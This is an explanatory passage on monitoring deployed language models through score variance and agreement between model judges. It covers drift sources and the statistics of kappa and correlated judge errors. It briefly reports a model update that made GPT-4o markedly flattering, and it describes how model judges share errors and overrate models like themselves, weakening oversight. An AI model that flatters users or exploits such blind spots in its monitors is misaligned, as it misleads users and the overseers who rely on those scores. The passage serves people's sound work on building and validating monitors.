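# Detecting instability in deployed AI systems from score variance and judge agreement

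## What is being monitored, and what can change

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants can get worse after deployment, so the companies that run them keep measuring them. A common way is to take some of a system's outputs and score each from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), using a test, a person or another language model. A language model that scores another system's outputs against written criteria is called a judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard shows the running average, and the team on duty gets an alert when the average falls.

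Operators often monitor two other signals alongside the average score, because an average hides a lot of detail. Score variance measures how widely recent scores spread around their mean. Judge agreement measures how often two or more judges give the same output the same score, or how close their scores are. Either signal can change for many reasons, and a worse system is only one of them. There is no settled procedure for deciding what an operator may conclude from a change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls validated monitoring methods "nascent".

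### A support assistant with two judges

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers. Each day the shop draws 50 of the assistant's replies at random. One judge scores every reply from 0 to 1 for whether it is correct and deals with the customer's problem. A second judge, a model from another developer, scores the same replies against the same criteria. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a pass.

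In the first thirty days, staff read many of the replies and were content with them. The first judge's 1,500 scores from those days, which average 0.80, are the shop's baseline. A baseline is the record of scores from a period when the operator accepted the system as healthy. The shop compares it with a window of the most recent scores, here the 50 from the latest day.

The shop is invented, but its setup is fairly ordinary. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support assistants at the digital bank Nubank, which also uses language models as judges and compares pairs of those judges.

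### Five links between a request and a score

A score on the shop's dashboard depends on the model weights, serving software, system prompt and tools, incoming requests, and judge, so a change in any of them can change the score.

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model acquires in training. The shop rents its model from a developer and calls it by name, and the same name can refer to different weights from one month to the next. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the name "chat-latest" was switched to a newer model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, probably in part for this reason. If the new weights produce friendlier replies that omit the deadline for returns more often, the shop's average score might fall from 0.80 to 0.74 even though the shop has changed nothing. Consumer products have had the same problem. According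 to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

**Serving software** is the code that prepares the input, runs the weights, picks the next word and sends each request to a server. It can fail while the weights stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. The model names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. At the shop, replies to customers who attach a photograph of a broken lamp would have scored badly for three days and then recovered, while replies to text-only questions would have scored the same as before.

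Faults of this kind can also be too rare to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. In a sample of 50 replies a day, a rate of 0.8% would produce one bad reply every two or three days, too few to notice on a chart. A full day at 16% would produce eight.

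**The system prompt and the tools** are under the operator's control. The system prompt holds standing instructions sent to the model with every request, and the tools are functions the model can call, such as one that looks up an order. Even one line in the system prompt can affect scores. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line telling its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the models then scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it. A shop that gave its assistant the same limit would probably see scores fall for complicated complaints and hold for simple questions.

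Changes to tools are harder to notice. Gupta and colleagues treat each tool's description as part of the prompt, because an unclear one leads the model to call the tool at the wrong time or with the wrong inputs. They also cut each tool's output to the few fields the model needs. If the shop's order lookup starts to return a warehouse date next to the delivery date, the assistant may quote the wrong one. Nubank versions the instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory separately, so an operator can at least match a fall in scores against a list of its own changes. Updates to the documents that an assistant consults belong on that list too, because they can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change in its code (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026).

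**Incoming requests** change as customers change, and this can move the average score even when the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. Suppose replies to parcel questions average 0.85 and replies to refund disputes average 0.60. If a normal day's 50 replies include 40 about parcels and 10 about disputes, the average is 0.80. If disputes rise to half of the replies after the holidays, the average drops to 0.725.

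There is decent evidence that real requests shift like this. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares prompts across time, user groups and regions in WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. On a similarity measure where values nearer 0 mean a larger shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. The paper's headline figure is a 73% average loss, which means that models trained on one set of prompts lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on prompts from the new setting. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%. The models were also small ones trained for the study, and a large general model may well suffer less.

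**The judge** is the last component that can change. It is usually a rented model too, but it is the easiest component to overlook because operators tend to treat it as a fixed standard. Li switched a judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a silent version change might do, and found that scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on two different kinds of text. That would raise the shop's average from 0.80 to between 0.83 and 0.87 overnight, and the shop might think its assistant had improved. A stricter scoring prompt lowers scores and makes a healthy assistant look faulty.

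### Live traffic and fixed probe sets

The shop's 50 daily replies come from live traffic, the requests that real customers send. Live traffic covers what customers care about, but it changes from day to day. The alternative is a fixed probe set, a group of inputs that the operator keeps unchanged and sends to the system repeatedly. If the shop asks the same 50 questions every morning, a surge in customers' refund disputes can't affect the result.

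A fixed probe set, however, detects changes only in the behavior it tests. OpenAI's results on its fixed test sets generally looked good before the GPT-4o update went out, but OpenAI admits that its deployment checks included no test for flattery. Some faults also appear only under particular kinds of use. Anthropic explains that one of the Claude Code bugs of spring 2026 made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A probe set of single questions would never have triggered that bug.

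Probes must also take the same path as customers' requests, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server will pass regardless of what happens to customer traffic. After its routing error, Anthropic committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Drift, instability and chance

System drift is a lasting change in the quality or behaviour of the monitored system, caused by changes to its weights, serving software, prompt or tools. For example, the system drifted when it began leaving out the returns deadline after the switch to new weights. A lasting improvement also counts as drift.

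Judge drift is a lasting change in how the judge scores the same outputs. Some operators assume it will happen. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that writes explanations for recommendations. People relabel about 300 explanations every week, and the judge's agreement with the human majority must be no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. A check that requires less human work is to have the current judge rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed set of outputs with stored human scores.

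Input drift is a lasting change in the mix of requests the system receives. Either customers or the operator can cause it. Gupta and colleagues mention that a company can raise satisfaction with its assistant by sending hard cases straight to human staff. The scores improve because the assistant gets easier questions.

Older writing on machine learning uses different categories. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* repeats the standard distinction between data drift, which is the same as input drift, and concept drift, where the right answer to a given input changes. A judge can miss concept drift. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant, every reply about the returns period becomes wrong, but the scores will show this only if somebody has updated the judge's criteria.

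Instability is an increase in how much the system's behaviour varies on the same input, whether or not its average changes. Some variation is normal because language models choose their words partly at random, and the differences between repeated runs of an unchanged system are its run-to-run variation. If the healthy assistant is asked ten times whether a customer can return an opened box, its replies may all score close to 0.80. An unstable assistant might give five replies that score 1.0 and five that score 0.6. The average is the same, but half the customers get a poor answer. One of the faults that Anthropic found in 2025, in the software that compiles the model's code for its chips, had a similar effect, as the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

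Finally, the average can move by chance, even when nothing in the chain has changed. The shop's traffic may still contain one dispute in five, but if one day's sample of 50 happens to include 15 disputes instead of 10, the average comes out at 0.775. Chance also affects how a conversation unfolds and how the judge scores it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test framework for voice assistants, divides the variance in its scores among the difficulty of the scenario, the course of the particular conversation and the randomness of the judge. The judge's share was minimal in its tests, but an operator using a different judge and different criteria can't count on that.

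*PRISM* (2026), a paper on company chatbots, attributes drift in production to both the randomness of language models and undisclosed changes in the software that serves them. Someone watching a dashboard may find this awkward, because the right response to randomness is to wait, while a software change is a reason to contact the supplier.

### The two signals

Score variance is the average squared distance of the scores in a window from their mean. It is useful because it can change when the mean does not. If the shop's assistant begins to give excellent replies to half its customers and mediocre ones to the rest, the mean may stay at 0.80 while the variance grows, and a monitor that compares the window's variance with the baseline's can raise an alarm. But 50 live replies answer 50 different questions, so their variance combines the assistant's inconsistency with differences in difficulty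 between requests and any variation the judge adds. Only repeated runs on the same input isolate the assistant's inconsistency.

Judge agreement compares the two judges' scores on each of the same 50 replies. Suppose both give the same pass or fail on 44 replies on a normal day. If that falls to 36, something has probably changed, though not necessarily the assistant. Some disagreement is normal. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that single judges were 86% consistent with themselves on repeated trials at a common randomness setting, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, separates within-judge stability from inter-judge agreement. A monitor should do the same, because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on the same reply will also disagree with other judges.

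People mean two different things by "agreement with independent judges". One is a check on a primary scorer. The shop relies on its first judge and uses the second to check whether it still can, so a fall in agreement from 44 to 36 is a reason to doubt the first judge. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) ran this kind of check for a customer-support assistant. All its benchmark judges ran on GPT-5.5, so the researchers gave other models the same prompt and inputs to see whether their choice of assistant depended on the judge model. The judges differed in their absolute rates, so the paper compares candidate assistants only under the same judge. For the same reason, a steady gap between the shop's two judges is no cause for alarm, but a change in the gap is worth investigating.

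Agreement can also mean agreement within a panel where no judge has precedence. Gupta and colleagues replace two human annotators with two judge models, and take high agreement as a sign that the criteria are clear and that the judges apply them consistently. In this sense, a fall from 44 to 36 may mean that the assistant has started to write replies on which reasonable judges differ, and it doesn't show that either judge in particular is at fault.

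High agreement can mislead the operator, whatever they use it for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation, because a chain of models that evaluate one another can amplify a shared preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy. The shop's two judges could agree on 44 of 50 replies every day while both pass well-written replies that give the wrong returns deadline.

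## Statistical theory: what the variance of recent scores measures

The shop calculates the variance of the scores for each day's 50 replies by adding up their squared distances from the mean and dividing by 49. Statisticians divide by 49 instead of 50 because the mean comes from the same scores, though with this many scores the difference is small. If the variance in the baseline month was 0.0225, the standard deviation, which is its square root, was 0.15, so a typical reply scored within about 0.15 of the 0.80 average.

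A rise in variance sometimes means that the shop's assistant has become erratic, but it can also have other causes. Under several common kinds of fault, variance barely changes or even falls.

### Three sources of spread

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write each score as a sum. They start with the system's average and add an amount for how hard the input is, an amount for how this particular reply turned out, the judge's usual leniency or strictness, and a remainder that includes the judge's noise. If these parts are independent, their variances add up. A single judge's leniency is the same for every reply, so it shifts the mean and leaves the variance alone. For a shop with one main judge, then:

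score variance = variance between inputs + run-to-run variance + judge noise

Suppose the shop's score variance of 0.0225 consists of 0.0135 from differences between inputs, 0.0054 from differences between runs and 0.0036 from judge noise. Most of the variance between inputs, 0.01, comes from the difference in average score between parcel questions (0.85) and refund disputes (0.60).

An assistant's inconsistency can account for a very small part of the variance in its scores. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and collected ten replies to each question. For GPT-5.2, they estimated a variance of 0.634 between questions, 0.076 between replies to the same question, and 0.564 for the remainder. If the variance between replies had doubled, the total variance would have risen by only 6%.

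Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges across the replies, because the lenient and strict ones then cancel out in the average. But the judges' differences still increase the variance, and for GPT-5.2 they would have added 0.339, or about a quarter. An operator who monitors variance can avoid this by subtracting each judge's own average before calculating the variance.

### Why it takes repeated runs

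To separate the three sources, the operator has to hold the reply or the question fixed. If the judge scores one stored reply several times, the scores differ only because of judge noise. If the assistant answers one question several times and the judge scores each answer once, the scores differ because of both run-to-run variation and judge noise. The operator can then subtract the judge noise already measured to estimate the run-to-run variation.

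Judge noise sometimes accounts for a large share of the variance in scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small judge models score the same stored responses 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance came from the judges giving the same response different scores. On the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a panel of three stronger judges, generating new replies produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rescoring old ones. Some tests avoid judge noise. For task completion, *EVA-Bench* compares the final state of a database with the expected state, so the same conversation always gets the same result.

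The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs:

intraclass correlation = variance between inputs ÷ (variance between inputs + variance within inputs)

At the shop, this correlation is 0.0135 ÷ 0.0225, or 0.60. It would be 1 if every run of a given question got the same score, and near 0 if knowing the question barely helped you predict the score. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting it next to accuracy for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work in several steps. They point out that two agents can both be 73% accurate while one has a correlation of 0.66 and the other, which is far less predictable, has a correlation of 0.30.

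The correlation is a ratio, though, so it can also fall when the inputs become more alike. On a test of questions that draw on several documents, Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search and 0.496 for GPT-5 with web search, and concluded that GPT-5 was less stable. Their figures partly support this, since they imply that the variance within questions rose from about 0.063 to 0.089. But roughly two-thirds of the fall in the correlation came from a drop in the variance between questions, which differed less in difficulty because GPT-5 got more of them right. An operator who wants to detect instability should chart the variance within inputs directly.

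The correlation also depends on the number of runs per question. On the hardest level of another test, it was 0.428 for GPT-4o with two runs and 0.304 with 64. An average of two runs contains half of the run-to-run variance, and the calculation counts this as variance between questions.

Asking the same questions repeatedly makes a rise in the assistant's run-to-run variance easier to detect. Any variance calculated from a sample varies by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For 50 independent scores with a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the standard error of the variance is √(2/49), or about 20% of the variance. Suppose the assistant's run-to-run variance doubles from 0.0054 to 0.0108. The variance of the day's live scores rises by 24%, which is 1.2 standard errors and easily mistaken for chance. If the shop instead gets its 50 replies by asking 25 fixed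 questions twice each, differences in difficulty no longer affect the result, and the same doubling raises the variance within questions from 0.0090 to 0.0144, or 60%. The standard error is larger, at 28%, but the rise is still 2.1 standard errors, nearly twice as many as with the live scores.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance across runs separately for each question and then averaging the results. This is far more precise than calculating the variance of the runs' average scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on the five averages had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

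### Pass/fail scores

Many monitors score each reply as a pass (1) or a fail (0). If a fraction p of the replies pass, the mean is p. Each pass lies 1 − p above the mean and each fail lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

The variance of pass/fail scores, p(1 − p), depends only on the pass rate p, so a chart of the variance adds no information to a chart of the pass rate. It can also mislead, because a system that passes 10% of the time has the same variance as one that passes 90% of the time. If the pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.16, which looks like instability, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.09 and makes a failing system look steadier.

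The choice of pass mark also changes the variance. EVA-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 3 for faithfulness to the assistant's instructions and information. Across its twelve systems, 56.4% of conversations pass if the pass mark is 2, and 24.4% pass if it is 3. The same ratings therefore produce pass/fail scores with a variance of 0.246 in the first case and 0.184 in the second.

The variance of pass/fail scores can't detect instability even when the pass rate stays constant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The total variance is 1/4, made up of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 from run to run. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to zero makes each answer always right or always wrong. The run-to-run variance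 disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, so the total doesn't change. Wang found much the same in real results from a coding test, where temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar total noise with a very different split. Conversely, an assistant could go from perfectly repeatable to highly erratic without changing the variance of its pass/fail scores.

Despite this, a published consistency measure is based on p(1 − p). Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, studied agents that follow written instructions to test websites. They wanted to know how often a test would give the same verdict if rerun, without running every new test many times. So they estimated each agent's success rate p on tests with known outcomes, took the standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)), and scored the agent's consistency as 1 − 2σ.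 An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score for a whole test is the average over its steps.

An agent that always fails also scores 1. Salva and Taguelmimt acknowledge that a high score for one of their models, Qwen 3 14B, indicates predictable behaviour but not necessarily correct behaviour. Their minimum standard is the "3-sigma" level from industrial quality control, which corresponds to a success rate of 93.32% and a σ of 0.2496. An agent with a success rate of 5% has a σ of 0.218 and would also meet the limit on σ, so the success rate has to be checked separately.

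The formula's second weakness is that a completely consistent agent can have a middling p. An agent that always passes the same 60% of its tests and always fails the rest has a p of 0.6 and a consistency score of 0.02. When Salva and Taguelmimt compared their estimates with 20 actual runs of each test, the average error was 11%. It was 2% for two of the three models but 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B, the weakest, whose consistency the measure often underestimated. This would happen if the model reliably passed some tests and reliably failed others, though the paper doesn't establish the cause.

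In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's pass rate, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of passing every task scores 0.04. They reasonably argue that the first agent is much easier to manage, because its operator can find the tasks it fails and route them elsewhere. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside the pass rate. The measure also overestimates consistency when each task is run only a few times. A task that the agent passes half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

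### Graded scores

With graded scores the variance is no longer a function of the mean, so it can in principle add something. (Using p(1 − p) here is a mistake that Miller found in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, where it made some error bars too wide. At the shop it would give 0.16 instead of 0.0225.)

Suppose a fault lowers the scores of a fraction f of the replies by an amount d, and it strikes at random. The mean falls by fd. Each score is now its old value minus either d or 0, and the variance of that subtracted amount is f(1 − f)d², by the same argument as for pass/fail scores. Since the fault is independent of the old scores, the variances add:

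new variance = old variance + f(1 − f)d²

The shop's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. If a fault lowers half the scores in a window of 50 by 0.10, it adds 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025, to the variance. The variance rises from 0.0225 to 0.0250, an increase of 11%, which is too small to distinguish from chance because the standard error is about 20%. If the fault hits every reply, f is 1 and the added variance is zero, because all the scores fall by the same amount and their spread doesn't change. The mean, however, falls by 0.10, which is 4.7 times its standard error of 0.15 ÷ √50, or 0.021.

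| Share of replies affected | Fall in mean | Fall in standard errors | Rise in variance | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.025 | 1.2 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 2.4 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.075 | 3.5 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 4.7 | 0% | 0.0 |

The mean is the stronger signal in every row, and the variance never gets close to being useful.

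Real faults don't always affect inputs at random, and a fault confined to one kind of question can reduce the variance. Suppose new weights lower the scores for parcel questions from 0.85 to 0.75 and leave refund disputes at 0.60. Four in five customers now get a worse answer. But the scores for the two kinds of question are now closer together, so the variance between inputs shrinks by 0.0064 and the total variance falls by 28%, which makes the assistant look more dependable on a chart of variance.

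### When variance is the better signal

The same formula shows when a fault is easier to detect from the variance than from the mean. When each change is divided by its standard error, the change in variance is larger if d exceeds about 1.4σ ÷ (1 − f), where σ is the ordinary standard deviation of the scores. The window size cancels out. For the shop, where σ is 0.15, a fault that affects only a few replies has to lower each of their scores by more than about 0.21 to be easier to detect from the variance. Variance is therefore good at finding faults that are rare and severe.

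The routing error at Anthropic is a fair model for this kind of fault. At its worst rate, it would have affected eight of the shop's 50 replies. If each of those replies scored 0.50 lower, the mean would fall by 0.08, or 3.8 standard errors, and the variance would rise by 149%, or more than seven standard errors. If only two of the 50 replies were affected, the mean would fall by less than one standard error, but the variance would still rise by about two.

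Variance also helps when good and bad replies alternate. If half the replies gain 0.10 and the other half lose 0.10, the mean doesn't change, but the variance rises by 0.01, or 44%, which is 2.2 standard errors in a single day. Whether that justifies an alarm depends partly on how often the shop checks the scores, a problem that control charts address. An increase that persists for a week is hard to attribute to chance.

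In the third case, offsetting changes leave the mean the same. Suppose an update raises the average score for replies about parcels from 0.85 to 0.90 and lowers the average for replies about disputes from 0.60 to 0.40. If one question in five is about a dispute, the overall mean stays at exactly 0.80, but the variance more than doubles, from 0.0225 to 0.0525. This is probably the best argument for putting variance on a dashboard. Even so, a shop that charted a separate mean for each kind of question would detect the fault about as easily and would also know which customers were affected. Variance is most useful when scores diverge between groups that nobody thought to chart separately.

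A rise in variance doesn't show that there is a fault, either. Even with no change in the assistant, the surge in disputes after the holidays would raise the variance between inputs from 0.0135 to 0.0191 and the total variance by 25%.

### Window length, correlated scores and the top of the scale

Longer windows make the variance estimate more precise, but slowly. With 200 scores, its standard error is still 10% of the variance. In the half-affected case, the shop would need about 650 replies, or thirteen days' worth, for the 11% rise in variance to equal two standard errors, but only 36 replies for the shift in the mean to do the same.

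In a rolling window, a lasting change in scores can cause only a temporary rise in variance. Until replies from after the change fill the window, it contains a mixture of old and new scores, and f in the formula is the share that are new. If the shop uses its latest 50 replies and a fault lowers every score by 0.30, the variance doubles after 25 replies. After 50, it is back to 0.0225 because the fault has lowered every score in the window by the same amount. The mean is still down at 0.50, but somebody watching only the variance would see a brief disturbance followed by a recovery.

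All of these standard errors assume that the scores are independent, but live replies often aren't. Several may come from the same conversation, or from twenty customers asking about the same delayed lorry. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error of the mean was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. If the shop's 50 replies came from ten conversations of five replies each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a conversation, they would estimate the mean about as precisely as 17 independent replies. The variance estimate would also be less reliable. Repeated runs need the same care, since asking 50 questions four times does not produce 200 independent scores.

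The 20% figure also assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but a healthy assistant's scores are often mostly high with a few very low. One or two very low scores can then dominate the variance and increase its standard error. In the extreme case of pass/fail scores with a 90% pass rate, the standard error is about 38% for a window of 50. The change in the routing example would then be fewer than seven standard errors. A safer method is to calculate the variance for each of the thirty baseline days and see how much it varied.

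Finally, scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the mean. An assistant that averages 0.98 therefore has a variance below 0.02, less than the shop's healthy 0.0225, even if it is erratic. As it gets worse, its scores move away from the ceiling and the variance tends to rise as the mean falls, so the two signals are no longer separate evidence. A more lenient judge moves scores toward the ceiling and tends to reduce their variance. In the MT-Bench results of Zhu and colleagues, one judge gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 9.88 out of 10 and another gave it 8.20, and the lenient judge's scores were only half as spread out.

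Zhu and colleagues estimated the run-to-run variance of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench as zero to three decimal places, and concluded that stronger models give more consistent output. They may well be right, but most of the judges rated both models above 8 out of 10, so the scores may have been too close to the top of the scale to show some real differences between the models' replies.

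## Statistical theory: what agreement between judges measures

The shop's two judges normally agree on 44 of 50 replies, which is a raw agreement of 0.88. Suppose the verdicts divide like this:

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| First judge fails | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 7 | 50 |

Both judges pass most replies, so they would often agree even if they never read them. Two judges that each passed 86% of replies at random would both pass 74% and both fail 2%, which makes 76% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

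kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the shop, kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends statistics like kappa because raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency when one verdict dominates. For example, two judges that each passed 98% of replies at random would agree on 96% of them.

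Correcting for chance makes the estimate noisier, though. With 50 replies, the standard error is about 0.05 for raw agreement and 0.19 for kappa. The shop would need about fifteen days of replies for a change of 0.1 in kappa to equal two standard errors.

Kappa compares two judges' verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha also handles larger panels, graded scores and missing scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

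For graded scores, disagreement is usually measured as the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same reply. The chance term is the average squared difference between two scores picked at random from the whole set.

The alpha of 0.80 often used as the threshold for good agreement doesn't carry over from one set of outputs to another, because alpha depends on how widely the scores are spread. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports an alpha of 0.867 for four judges on 250 responses. The sample contained 50 responses from each fifth of the scale, and such a wide spread makes the chance term large. If scores cover the scale evenly, an alpha of 0.867 corresponds to an average squared difference between judges of about 0.022. At the shop, where scores have a variance of only 0.0225, judges who differed by that much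 would get an alpha of about 0.51.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose each judge gives the right verdict on a fraction a of replies, and the judges' errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two judges give yes-or-no verdicts, make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), both are right on 81% of replies and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two such judges that were each right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82%. Judges that make all the same errors always agree, whatever their accuracy.

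Most real pairs of judges fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, two judges with the same accuracy a agree with probability 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). The shop can't work out its judges' accuracy from their agreement rate of 0.88 alone, because that rate would fit two independent judges with 94% accuracy, two with 85% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.53, or two with 50% accuracy and a correlation of 0.76.

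Human labels can help reveal shared errors, because independent judges match each other less often than they match the truth (0.82 against 0.90 in the example). If two judges match each other more often than they match careful human labels, they probably share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern in both language models and "decision models", a separate kind of automated judge. The paper's possible explanations include overly literal reading of the criteria and a shared reluctance to award top marks. Disagreement among the human raters may also contribute, and the data can't separate these causes.

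High agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are measuring quality. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, had four judges rank the models. Their rankings had a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper says this suggests that the judges were responding to differences in quality. They may have been, but a shared taste in legal prose would also produce high agreement. A ranking also compares averages over many answers, so judges can agree on it almost perfectly while often disagreeing about single answers. An operator who monitors one assistant needs agreement on single answers.

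### Kappa can rise as the system gets worse

Suppose both judges catch 90% of failures and pass 90% of good replies, with independent errors. The judges never change, but the assistant does:

| Replies that are failures | Replies each judge fails | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

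Raw agreement stays at 0.82 because the judges are equally accurate on good and bad replies. Kappa more than doubles when failures rise from 5% to 20%, because the judges mark more replies as failures, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. A team that used kappa to measure system health would mistake this rise in failures for an improvement.

Raw agreement isn't generally stable either. If both judges catch only 70% of failures but pass 95% of good replies, the same increase in failures lowers raw agreement from 0.89 to 0.84 and raises kappa from 0.27 to 0.46, so the same verdicts could be read as a decline or an improvement. A chart of kappa should therefore appear beside a chart of each judge's pass rate, because if the pass rates have moved, a change in kappa may have nothing to do with how well the judges are working.

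### Do judges make independent errors?

In these calculations, two judges are independent only if, once the shop knows whether a reply is good or bad, the first judge's verdict doesn't help it predict the second's. Operators often hope to achieve this by choosing judges from different developers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models err differently. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures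 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, which is closer to what a judge does. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating makes every model appear to deviate in the same direction.

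Shared errors can also hide the monitored system's faults. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A judge given written criteria and the shop's returns policy may do better than one relying on its own answers.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity that has the same form as kappa but calculates the chance term from the models' accuracies instead of from how often each gives a particular verdict. For pass/fail verdicts, the chance term is a² + (1 − a)² when both judges have accuracy a. Two independent judges with 90% accuracy therefore score 0 on this measure, although their kappa was 0.25 or 0.53 in the table above. The measure isolates agreement in the judges' mistakes,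 whereas kappa also counts agreement that comes from both judges detecting real failures. If the shop's judges are each 90% accurate and agree on 88% of replies, they score (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. To calculate this, the shop needs human labels from which to estimate accuracy.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

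A shop that switched to an assistant more like its judges could therefore see higher scores that the judges agree on, even if the replies were no better. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as their accuracy rose. They acknowledge that these findings are correlations and that their similarity measure relied on multiple-choice questions.

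Later studies put a number on what shared errors cost a panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

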